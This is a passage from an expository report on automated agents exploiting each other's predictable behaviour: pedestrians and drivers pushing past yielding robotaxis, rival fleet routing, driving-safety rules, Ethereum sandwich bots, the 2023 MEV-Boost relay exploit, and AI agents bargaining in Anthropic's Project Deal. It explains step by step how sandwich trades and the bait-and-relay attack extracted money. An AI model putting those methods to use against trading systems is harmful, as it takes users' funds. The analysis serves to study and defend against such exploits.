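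Limits on queries would make such attacks harder. The robot experiments used 20 million simulated steps, far more than a firm could make unnoticed through ordinary purchases. But a firm could practice on an open model with similar weaknesses and save its queries for a final check, much as players first learned the ring attack from games against KataGo. A developer can use the same methods to attack its own product before release, although the Go results suggest that competitors are still likely to find exploits it missed.

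## Automated vehicles on shared roads and the rules for them, 2017 to 2026

Anyone on a public street can test how an automated car responds by stepping in front of it or cutting it off with another car. Developers design these cars above all to avoid collisions, so they usually stop, and people who have seen one stop can expect the same the next time.

### Why constant yielding invites others to push in

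Suppose an automated car and a human driver reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same time. Each can wait or go. The table gives invented delays in seconds, with the automated car's delay first, and counts a near-collision as a 60-second delay for each side.

| | Driver waits | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car waits | 10, 10 | 5, 0 |
| Automated car goes | 0, 5 | 60, 60 |

If the automated car always waits, the driver loses 10 seconds by waiting and nothing by going. The driver's best response is to go, and the automated car loses 5 seconds at every meeting. Going is an exploit because the driver would lose 60 seconds by doing it against a car that did not give way.

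A car that always went would lose no time, since drivers who knew its policy would wait. But a developer can't responsibly commit to driving at people. Human drivers fall somewhere in between. If the other car goes with probability p, going costs the driver 60p seconds on average, and waiting costs

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

Going loses less time on average than waiting only if p is below 10/65, or about 15%. If the driver counts a crash as a loss of a million seconds, a chance of about one in 100,000 is enough to make waiting the better choice.

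Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied similar reasoning to crosswalks. People who step into the road normally face a small risk that the driver is distracted, drunk or a sociopath, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. Automated cars remove most of that risk, so Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to cross whenever they liked. He compared the passenger's experience to driving along a street full of small children with no adults around. The slow trips might put people off automated cars. Cities could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or accept the change and give pedestrians more street space.

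The argument holds only if the car has enough room to brake, as Millard-Ball acknowledged in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. People must also be able to tell which cars are automated, a condition that The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* emphasizes. Volvo once planned to leave its test cars unmarked so that people couldn't recognize them. Today's robotaxis are easy to recognize by their visible sensors and empty driver's seats.

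In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) warned that human drivers as well as pedestrians might dominate the road at the expense of automated cars, and suggested that cities might need new traffic rules.

### Experiments with cars that push back

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested the bridge problem in an online game. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. For one group, the automated car backed off the bridge whenever the participant drove onto it. Sixteen of the 18 people took advantage of this at least once, and all 16 did it again. One described the car as "completely submissive".

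In the other group, the car retaliated in the round after a participant forced it back. It drove onto the bridge and stayed there for about 18 seconds, honking, so that the participant could earn no more than two cents. Of the 31 people in this group who forced the car back at least once, only 17 did it again.

The researchers chose the retaliation by solving

maximize V(π, M(π)) subject to W(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

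Here π is the car's policy, M(π) is the driver's best response to it, and V and W are what the car and the driver then earn. The limit θ was two cents. Without a limit, the solution is the ordinary Stackelberg policy, in which the car always crosses first, even when the driver has the right of way. Blocking the bridge forever would be the harshest punishment, but it would also hurt the car. The limit produces a punishment between these extremes.

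The experiment did not separate the effect of the honking from that of the delay. Retaliation would also work less well in traffic, where each encounter is usually with a different driver. Two companies' fleets could meet thousands of times, so retaliation between fleets is more plausible, but it would delay passengers and other traffic.

The car could instead yield most of the time but not always. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a real vehicle and 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. As a person and the vehicle approached each other, the vehicle repeatedly chose between two speeds. Its chance of slowing down rose as the distance shrank but never reached 100%. The pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle in 43%.

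The pedestrians behaved as if contact with the vehicle were about as bad as a three-second delay, though anyone would consider a real collision far worse. Soni and Fox suggest that people also dislike a vehicle coming too close, so a car could deter them without a real threat of injury. But the vehicle moved at only 0.2 meters per second, and the participants knew that a person on board could stop it. That person made an emergency stop in three cases, and the pedestrians involved later said they had been testing the safeguard on purpose.

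A car can also exploit how people respond. In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, designed a simulated car that predicted a driver's best response to each possible maneuver and chose the one with the best result. Its maneuvers included merging in front of a driver to slow the driver down and backing up slightly at an intersection to get the driver to go first. The car was an optimizer in the sense used for learning algorithms, except that it planned around a driver's immediate reactions instead of a learning rule.

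### What has happened on real streets

In 2009 one of Google's test cars could not get through a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept edging forward. Google later programmed its cars to edge forward as well. In September 2024 two men in San Francisco blocked a Waymo robotaxi by standing in front of it while they asked its passenger for her phone number. These cases show that people take advantage of cautious cars, but nobody has published a reliable count of how often they do.

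Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, said in 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive because overly passive cars disrupted traffic. The right amount of assertiveness is hard to find. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that on November 6, 2026, a Waymo came up behind police cars that were holding back traffic on a California freeway while a crew cleared debris. It edged toward an opening beside them, and the officers closed the gap. One incident does not show that the more assertive settings were to blame. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California banned Waymo from its freeways that month after several incidents, and that the company recalled its cars for a software update.

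Robotaxis from different companies now meet regularly in Austin, Texas, where Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla all carry passengers. In October 2026 a bystander filmed one car from each company blocking one another on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides, and none got through. The Waymo kept inching forward while Tesla's Cybercab repeatedly tried to reverse out of the way, according to the bystander's account in 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) mentions earlier standoffs between two cars. In another incident, a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, 2026).

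There is no documented case of one company's robotaxis exploiting another's. The three-way standoff was a failure to coordinate, and the wrong turn was an error. Showing exploitation would require evidence that one company's cars treated another's differently because of how the other's cars respond, and gained from it.

A company could easily collect such information, since its cars can recognize a rival's model and record every encounter. If Cybercabs reliably reversed for anything that inched forward, a program trained on those recordings might learn to inch forward at Cybercabs without being told to, though so far this is only a possibility.

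Developers competed more directly in November 2021, when Hyundai held a race for several teams' automated cars on congested streets in Seoul. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2022), in *Design, Field Evaluation, and Traffic Analysis of a Competitive Autonomous Driving Model*, describe the winning car, which overtook slow vehicles and changed lanes to escape congestion. They warn that such driving could become adversarial if many cars did it. They compare the paths of five cars but do not test whether any car exploited another's responses.

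### Rival fleets that compete by choosing routes

Fleet operators can also affect one another without their cars meeting, because they decide which roads the cars take. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) shows how one operator could choose routes to attract customers. In its example, two identical roads connect the same places, and a trip on either takes 1 + q units of time, where q is the share of all cars on that road. People can drive themselves or let the operator drive and route their car. For 90% of them, time in an automated car feels 0.7 times as long as time driving, and for the other 10% it feels 1.3 times as long.

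If traffic splits evenly, every trip takes 1.5. The majority join the fleet because the trip feels like 1.05 to them. The rest drive themselves because a trip in the fleet would feel like 1.95.

The operator can win over people who dislike automation by making traffic unpredictable. Each day it picks one road at random, sends 90% of the cars there, and puts these people on the quiet road. Anyone who drives independently has to choose a road without knowing which one will be crowded.

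| | Actual trip | How it feels in the fleet | Average trip when driving independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes automation (90%) | 1.9 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Dislikes automation (10%) | 1.1 | 1.43 | 1.5 |

Everyone now prefers the fleet, but the average trip has risen 21%, from 1.5 to 1.82, and most of the operator's customers are worse off than before. Independent drivers also have to allow for the worst case. If each minute late is twice as bad as each minute early, they do best to allow 1.9 every day, which raises their total burden from 1.5 to 1.9.

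The example above has only one fleet. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, simulated two rival fleets, with 200 drivers and 300 days of travel, again on two identical roads. A trip on a road with q cars takes 5 × [1 + (q/100)²] minutes. If the cars split evenly, every trip takes 10 minutes. If 150 cars take one road and 50 the other, the trips take 16.25 and 6.25 minutes, and the average is 13.75 minutes.

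Random routing won more customers than splitting cars evenly when there was only one fleet. With two fleets, a randomizing fleet did slightly better than a rival that split its cars evenly, but it had no consistent advantage over another randomizer. The researchers concluded that once one fleet randomizes, its rival cannot stay competitive by splitting its cars evenly. The operators also gained by promising much faster trips than they could deliver. This advantage lasted for random routing, even though the simulated drivers trusted a fleet less after each broken promise.

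The simulated operators charge no fares. A city pays them out of traffic taxes according to their number of users, so it could change their incentives by paying them according to

(1 − μ) × market share + μ × (best possible average trip / actual average trip)

The weight μ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose randomizing would raise a fleet's market share from 40% to 50% but lengthen the average trip from 10 to 13.75 minutes. Randomizing would then raise the fleet's score from 0.40 to 0.50 if μ = 0, but lower it from 0.70 to 0.61 if μ = 0.5. In the simulations, even routing became competitive at a weight of about 0.5. The remedy depends on a payment system that no city uses, and most of the simulations assumed that operators already knew how each driver felt about automation.

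*Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) modeled four ride-hailing companies on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 one-way links. Each company ran both automated and human-driven cars. The study varied how far a company's automated cars could stray from the fastest route while carrying passengers. When only one company had this freedom, it earned substantially more than its rivals. When all four had it, profits from automated cars also rose, but more travelers chose to drive themselves.

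Passengers paid at least part of the extra profit, so it did not necessarily come from the other companies. Fares in the model include a charge for time lost to congestion, and the average fare for an automated ride rose as companies gained more control over routes. The model calculates a stable outcome directly, so no company in it learns how another responds.

When several cars learn at the same time, they may fail to settle on good routes. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 commuters choosing between two routes. A single automated car soon learned the better one. When ten learned at the same time, several standard algorithms still had not found it after 8,000 simulated days, a problem that a developer testing one car at a time would miss.

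### The American plan for car-to-car radio

Rival companies' cars could avoid some of these conflicts by communicating. In 1999 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set aside 75 megahertz of radio spectrum for road safety. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed requiring all new cars and light trucks to broadcast their position and movements to nearby vehicles. The proposal would have let automakers decide what their cars did with the information.

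The agency estimated that the radios would cost $135 to $301 per vehicle. It expected them to prevent at least 425,000 crashes a year after three decades, mostly at intersections, where a radio can detect a car hidden behind a building or a truck.

The best argument for a mandate was that a radio helps only if the other car has one too. If 10% of cars carry radios and cars meet at random, both cars have one in only 1% of encounters. If 50% carry them, both have one in 25% of encounters. The first buyers would pay for equipment they could almost never use, so no automaker had much reason to go first. Toyota announced in 2018 that it would fit the radios to its American cars from 2021, but suspended the plan in 2019.

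Opponents pointed out that a mandate would also take decades to reach most cars, while cameras and radar on a car help its owner immediately. They worried about hacking and tracking. Automakers disagreed over whether to use radios related to Wi-Fi, as the agency proposed, or newer ones based on mobile phone technology. The two types of radio cannot communicate directly, so a mandate for the wrong one could have locked in an obsolete design. Cable and technology companies wanted the mostly unused spectrum for home Wi-Fi.

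The proposal stalled within a year, and the agency formally withdrew it in November 2023. The FCC had already voted in 2020 to give 45 of the 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar uses and to reserve the remaining 30 for the phone-based technology. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2022. The FCC issued its final rules in 2024 and gave users of the older radios two years to stop using them. That year, the US Department of Transportation also published a voluntary plan to cover a fifth of the main highway network by 2028.

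The European Commission proposed common specifications in 2019 that favored the Wi-Fi type of radio. Member states blocked the proposal, even though it would not have forced automakers to install radios. Volkswagen has fitted the Wi-Fi radios to some models anyway. China reserved spectrum for the phone-based type in 2018 and chose 20 cities in 2024 for large trials that connect cars with roadside equipment. As of 2026, none of the three requires car-to-car radios in all new cars.

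### What signed messages prove

The 2017 proposal relied on the *basic safety message*, a standard message that a car sends up to ten times a second. It contains a temporary identifier, the time, and the car's position, speed, heading, acceleration, steering angle, braking status and size. European cars with radios send a similar message.

These messages describe what a car is doing but include little about what it will do next. In the Austin standoff, each car would have reported that it was standing still or barely moving, which the others could already detect. To settle who goes first, cars would need messages for proposing, accepting and refusing maneuvers. Standards bodies have worked on such messages, but the American proposal did not include them. Traffic lights can also broadcast messages. In the Seoul race, Lee and colleagues' car received each intersection's name, the state of its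 signal and the time until the next change.

To stop outsiders from sending false messages, each car attaches a digital signature and a certificate from a trusted authority to every message. A receiver can then check that a registered device sent the message and that nobody altered it in transit. The signature does not prove that the content is true. A car approaching an intersection at 20 kilometers per hour could report 50 with a valid signature, and another car might wait for it unnecessarily. Such a report resembles the false announcements in the restaurant-bill game.

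Receivers can compare a message with what their own cameras and radar detect, but not when the sender is around a corner, where the radio is most useful. Receivers can also report suspicious messages to the authority, which can cancel the sender's certificates.

Privacy protections make this harder. A car switches certificates every few minutes so that nobody can follow it around a city, but this also prevents other cars from recognizing one that lied to them the day before. A rival company therefore could not build up a record of whom to trust. Only the authority could link a car's certificates, and if it did, the signed messages would be strong evidence against a company whose cars lied regularly, because the company could hardly deny having sent them.

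### Shared rules for safe driving

Cars that cannot communicate can still follow the same rules. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, published a set called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The following car travels at speed v and the leading car at w. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the leading car brakes at its maximum rate, B. The following car keeps accelerating at rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at rate b, the minimum rate it is committed to using. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

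Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 meters per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 meters

If the following car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls from 40 meters to 22. Developers have a reason to choose optimistic values, because other drivers are more likely to cut into the longer gap.

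Other rules in the set forbid reckless cutting in, require a car to avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another, and define right of way as something a driver gives, not takes. If every car followed the rules and its sensors worked correctly, no car would cause a collision. But a car that follows them must give way to anyone who takes its right of way, so the rules do not solve the problem at the one-lane bridge.

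IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by an international engineering association, builds on this approach. It lists what developers should assume about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but leaves the values to developers or regulators, so two companies can follow the standard and still leave very different gaps behind the car in front. Adoption is voluntary, as with the internet's guidelines for congestion control.

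The United Nations rules are more specific, and the countries that apply them use them to approve cars for sale. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a highway. It originally limited these systems to 60 kilometers per hour. At that speed, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 meters, behind the car in front. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 kilometers per hour and allowed automated lane changes. The UN's vehicle forum also prepared a broader regulation for automated driving, planned for adoption in June 2026. It relies more on audits of a developer's safety evidence than on fixed distances.

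### Whether published minimums help the rivals they are meant to restrain

The original Regulation 157 also defined when an automated car must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in front of it. If the closing speed is v meters per second, the car must prevent a collision whenever the time until impact is more than

v/12 + 0.35 seconds

If a car cuts in while traveling 6 meters per second slower than the automated car behind it, the threshold is 0.85 seconds, or a gap of 5.1 meters. Anyone who reads the regulation knows that an approved car must be able to cope with a gap only slightly larger than this, if the sideways movement is visible early enough. A rival could program its cars to take such gaps in front of automated cars and leave more room for human drivers, who might not brake in time.

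Keeping the threshold secret would not prevent this for long. A company with hundreds of cars on the road can work it out by observing how a rival's cars respond, much as the Norwegian traders learned Timber Hill's rule by trading with it. Secrecy would mainly hinder small companies, safety researchers and regulators, who have fewer cars to learn from. A published minimum also reduces the damage from a wrong guess, because a car that misjudges how quickly another can stop may cause a crash.

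It matters more whether the rules also limit what a car may do to others. The amended Regulation 157 permits an automated lane change only if a car approaching from behind would not have to brake harder than about 3 meters per second squared. Cars bound by that limit cannot legally use most of the gaps that their developer could identify from the cut-in threshold. When rules only require cars to tolerate aggressive maneuvers, rival developers can work out how aggressive their own cars can be, but a matching limit on those maneuvers removes much of the benefit.

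Such limits protect automated cars from one another better than from people. A robotaxi company needs permission to operate, and robotaxis record nearly everything around them, so a rival could give a regulator video of the company's repeated violations. Since July 2026, California law has also let police issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Pedestrians need no permission to cross the road, and police rarely pursue a driver for taking someone else's right of way.

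Developers could still gain small advantages without breaking the rules. A car that edges forward on every narrow street breaks no limit on braking or distance, but it would get through first whenever the other car's policy was to reverse. Regulators would have to compare many encounters to notice the pattern, and the companies hold most of the recordings.

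## Trading bots on public blockchains, 2019 to 2026

The Norwegian traders had to trade with Timber Hill's program to find out how it set prices. On a public blockchain, they could have looked up every trade it had made. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. On Ethereum, one of the largest, people can exchange digital tokens without a broker, and the ledger permanently records which account made each trade. Anyone can therefore study how a trading bot has behaved.

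Anyone can normally see a new order before it takes effect, because it waits in a public queue until a computer on the network adds it to the ledger in a *block*, a batch of transactions. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and whoever assembles the block decides the sequence of the trades in it. The profit available from choosing that sequence is called *maximal extractable value*, or MEV.

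### A sandwich trade in numbers

Many exchanges on Ethereum use a *liquidity pool*, which holds two tokens and sets prices by a formula. In a common version, the two quantities multiplied together must stay the same after every trade. Suppose a pool holds $1 million in a dollar-backed token and 1 million units of a token called X. Ignoring fees, a user who spends $10,000 should receive

1,000,000 − 10¹²/1,010,000 ≈ 9,901 X

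The price may change while the order waits, so the user agrees to accept as few as 9,800 X. A bot that sees the order can make a *sandwich trade*:

1. The bot spends $5,000 and receives 4,975 X, which raises the price.
2. The user's order goes through at the higher price and brings in 9,803 X.
3. The bot sells its 4,975 X for $5,100.

The bot gains $100, and the user gets about 1% less than expected. Without the user's order between its two trades, the bot would have got back only its $5,000. The published minimum shows the bot how far it can push the price. If the user had set a minimum of 9,850 X, the bot could have made only about half as much.

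*When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an analysis posted on the forum of the research organization Flashbots, describes a trade made on March 10, 2026. A user paid $625 for 0.2971 ether, Ethereum's currency, but should have received 0.3033, a loss of about $13, or 2%.

### Bots that bid for position

Several bots often find the same opportunity, and *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) documented how they competed to be first. Block producers generally put the transactions with the highest fees first, so when a bot saw a competitor's transaction in the public queue, it replaced its own with a copy that offered a higher fee. The competitor did the same, and the bidding continued until the next block appeared.

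Daian and colleagues called these contests *priority gas auctions*, after gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. The auctions resembled the bidding wars on Overture, except that a losing bot could still owe a fee for its failed transaction. The winning bot passed part of its profit to the block producer. They warned that large profits of this kind could destabilize the blockchain, because a block producer might try to replace recent blocks to capture the profit in them.

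### Tokens made to trap sandwich bots

A bot that buys ahead of every promising order is easy to bait. In 2021 a trader created a token called Salmonella, which worked normally for its owner but gave anyone else only 10% of what they bought, while signaling that the full amount had arrived. The trader set up a liquidity pool for it and placed orders that looked profitable to sandwich. Bots bought Salmonella ahead of those orders and then could not sell it as planned.

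CoinDesk's *Bad Sandwich* (2021) reported that a bot belonging to Ethermine, a group of block producers, spent about 130 ether on Salmonella and a similar token called Listeria. The trader made roughly $250,000. One of the victims, itself a sandwich trader, then built a similar trap and caught more bots, according to *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), a defense brief in the later prosecution.

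The bots had relied on the pool's price formula and assumed that the token would behave like any other. A small test purchase and sale would have exposed Salmonella, but a trap built more slowly can pass such tests. Gizmodo's *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot ‘Jaredfromsubway’ Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* describes one that caught Ethereum's best-known sandwich bot in 2026. Over several weeks, someone created 66 fake tokens and pools that seemed to offer profitable trades.

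To make those trades, the bot had to let the trapper's programs move some of its tokens. The first trades used up each permission immediately. Later ones left part of the permission unused, and once enough unused permission had accumulated, the trapper used it to take about $7.5 million in genuine tokens. The trapper apparently relied only on the bot granting whatever permission a profitable trade required, not on a stolen password or a flaw in the blockchain's code.

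### Private channels and MEV-Boost

Users can avoid sandwich bots by sending orders through a private channel directly to the people who assemble blocks, so that the bots cannot see the orders in time to trade ahead of them. The channel's operator can still see the orders, and users have to trust the operator not to leak them or profit from them. Private channels also did not end extraction, because bots could use them too. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) set out to measure extraction through these channels.

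Since September 2022, Ethereum has randomly selected the proposer of each block from participants called *validators*, who each deposit 32 ether. Arranging a block for maximum profit takes skill, which would give large validators an advantage. Flashbots therefore released *MEV-Boost*, an optional program that lets a validator get a finished block from a specialist called a *builder*.

If a builder showed its block to a validator before the sale, the validator could copy the profitable trades. MEV-Boost solves this problem with an intermediary called a *relay*. Bots send groups of trades to builders, who send complete blocks to the relay. The relay shows the validator only a short summary of the block, called a *header*, and the payment on offer. After the validator signs the header, the relay publishes the full block.

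A validator that then publishes a different block breaks Ethereum's rules and can lose part of its deposit. Its block would also have to compete with the relay's, which has a head start. With MEV-Boost, builders no longer had to trust thousands of validators, but everyone had to trust the relay. About 90% of validators used MEV-Boost, according to the US government's indictment in the case that followed.

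### How bots lost $25 million in April 2023

The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno used bait together with a flaw in a relay. They had planned for several months and "learned the trading behaviors" of their targets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. They also became validators and waited for a turn to propose a block.

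The brothers placed eight bait orders in the public queue. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) explains that these orders accepted any price. Such an order makes an enormous purchase worthwhile for a bot. In the pool described earlier, a bot facing a $10,000 order with no minimum could first spend $4 million on 800,000 X. The user would then receive only 399 X, and the bot could sell its X for about $4,009,600, taking nearly all of the user's money. The bot's plan is safe only if all three trades happen in the right order.

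When their turn came, the brothers signed a header with two fields set to zero. The relay checked the signature but not the fields. It tried to publish the block and, although Ethereum's computers rejected it as invalid, then revealed its contents to the brothers. Because the block had been rejected, it could not compete with one of their own.

They built a new block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with sales of tokens they already owned. In the example, someone with 800,000 X, worth $800,000 at the original price, could sell them right after the bot's purchase and collect the bot's entire $4 million. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that prosecutors at trial described a bot that had paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

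The brothers needed weaknesses in both the bots and the relay. If the relay had worked properly, the bots would have sandwiched the bait orders and the brothers would have lost money. Without the bait, they would have seen only the trades that happened to be in that block. The bait exploited the bots' policy, while getting the relay to reveal the block was closer to a break-in.

Most other relays had the same flaw, so a single error exposed much of the network. They ran either Flashbots' open-source program or another one with the same mistake. Sharing software also made the repair faster. Flashbots heard about the attack at 6:41 a.m. on April 3 and released a patch at 10:06, and relays began installing it 47 minutes later.

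Ethereum's own penalty was too small to prevent the attack. Even losing a full deposit of 32 ether would have cost the brothers only $64,000 at $2,000 per ether. Such a penalty discourages ordinary cheating but not an attack that brings in $25 million at once.

### The prosecution and the acquittal

The government charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. Wire fraud requires a false statement or misleading omission that is *material*, meaning it could influence the person or system receiving it. Prosecutors initially pointed to the bait orders and the signed header. They later argued mainly that anyone who acts as a validator implicitly promises to behave like a legitimate one, according to a brief by the DeFi Education Fund (2025), a group that supports blockchain finance.

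The defense replied that nobody had made such a promise. It said the bait orders were real offers to trade, the relay's code was public, and Ethereum had no terms of use. In their memorandum, the brothers also described the victims as market manipulators whose own trades had caused their losses. They argued that they could not have known that trapping a sandwich bot might be a crime, because nobody appeared to have prosecuted the creator of Salmonella.

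The memorandum's argument that the false header could not have caused the losses is weak. It relies on the claim that the bots had already traded their money away by then, but Flashbots' timeline shows that their purchases took effect only in the block that the brothers assembled after the relay had revealed the original block's contents. The argument about fair notice is stronger. Prosecutors compared the case to spoofing, but futures traders agree to exchange rules against spoofing, as the DeFi Education Fund pointed out, and Ethereum's validators had agreed to no similar rules.

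In closing arguments, prosecutors called the scheme a "bait and switch" and the defense compared it to stealing a base in baseball, according to Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*. Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw, reports that the jurors gave the judge a second notice of deadlock on November 7, 2025, and the trial ended without a verdict.

On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges. She ruled that the false fields were not material because the relay never read them, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The scheme might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost, but that did not make it fraud. Chowdhary reports there will be no retrial.

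The ruling does not make such schemes legal in general. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right or moral, or whether it violated laws the government had not charged them under, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She also stressed that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against this conduct. The Norwegian traders had been acquitted even though their market had such rules.

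Under Clarke's reasoning, if the relay had checked the fields and accepted a clever forgery, the forgery would have influenced it and might have counted as material. Oddly, fraud law may therefore protect careless software less than careful software. This encourages developers to check what they receive, but the bots' owners lost the money, and they did not run the relay.

### Repairs and a replacement for the relay

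In the first repair, relays stopped revealing a block's contents unless they had successfully published the block. This extra step took time, and even short delays matter in a system with 12-second intervals. Flashbots' *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) linked the delay to a rise in competing blocks. According to Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake*, five patches, together with existing delays and validators' strategies, briefly made the network unstable on April 6.

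While investigating, developers found that a validator could also request a block so late that the relay would reveal the block's contents but have no time to publish it. If the validator also had the next turn, it could then use what it had learned. Relays began refusing requests made more than two seconds into a validator's turn. Some honest validators then missed their turns, so the relays extended the limit to three seconds. A relay cannot distinguish a slow connection from a deliberate delay, so any limit either excludes some honest validators or leaves dishonest ones enough time to attack.

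Ethereum's developers now plan to build the separation of builders and proposers into the blockchain's own rules, in an upgrade called Glamsterdam. Chowdhary's *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (2026) reported that a trial on a test network was set for October 26. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) gives a later date, December 15, and says the developers have not yet scheduled the upgrade for the main network.

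With this change, builders and validators could deal with each other without a trusted relay, but they would depend more on Ethereum's code, where a mistake could affect everyone and take longer to correct. Flashbots warned in 2023 that variants of the relay's weaknesses might also appear in a built-in system. Builders would still decide the order of trades, so the upgrade would not by itself stop sandwiching.

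### How much sandwich bots still take

Sandwiching on Ethereum has declined. Cointelegraph's *Exclusive data from EigenPhi reveals that sandwich attacks on Ethereum have waned* covers more than 95,000 attacks between November 2024 and October 2025, a period in which the amount extracted fell from nearly $10 million a month to about $2.5 million, even though trading grew. Traders lost around $60 million over the year, but the bots' profit margin was only 5% because most of the money went to block builders.

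Private channels probably explain part of the decline. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* found that by March 2026 they carried 85% of trades on Ethereum's token exchanges and 95% of the trading volume. It also found serious errors in EigenPhi's public figures for that month, which put sandwich bots' profits over 30 days at $4.75 million. Three attacks accounted for 99% of this, and their true profit was close to zero. In one, EigenPhi's software had valued an almost worthless token at $4.999 billion per unit.

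Correcting the three errors reduces the average profit per attack from about $76 to less than $1, and the average loss per sandwiched trade from about $98 to $22. Across all trading on Ethereum's exchanges, the loss averages about 37 cents per $10,000 traded. The 2025 figures also came from EigenPhi and might contain similar errors, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

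## AI agents that bargain with one another, 2025 and 2026

AI agents that bargain in ordinary language are harder to study from outside than the sandwich bots on Ethereum, which followed narrow rules and whose past trades anyone could look up. The agents' conversations are usually private, and the same agent can word an offer in many ways. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart already has agents from the firm Pactum negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. If the suppliers also use agents, a weakness in either side's model could cost that side money on every contract. Researchers have begun to measure such losses, mostly by testing which model bargains better. Fewer experiments test whether one agent learns another's habits and profits from them.

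### Anthropic's Project Deal

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran for staff in its San Francisco office. Sixty-nine employees each received $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

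Four copies of the market ran in parallel with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

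Because the models were assigned at random, the researchers could compare prices for the same item when different models traded it. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05.

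If these two effects are additive, an item costs $5.13 more, or about a quarter of the mean price, when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. Two Opus agents would agree on nearly the same price as two Haiku agents, so the price differences mainly moved money from one person to another. The better model also created some extra trade, since people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each.

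The true effect on prices may be smaller, because agents chose their own trading partners and Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder. The company reports that Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this comparison doesn't adjust for differences between items.

The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants saw their results from all four markets before they learned which one was real. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey can't rule out a modest preference for Opus. Timber Hill changed its trading program because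 it could see its losses, but a person who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to change agents.

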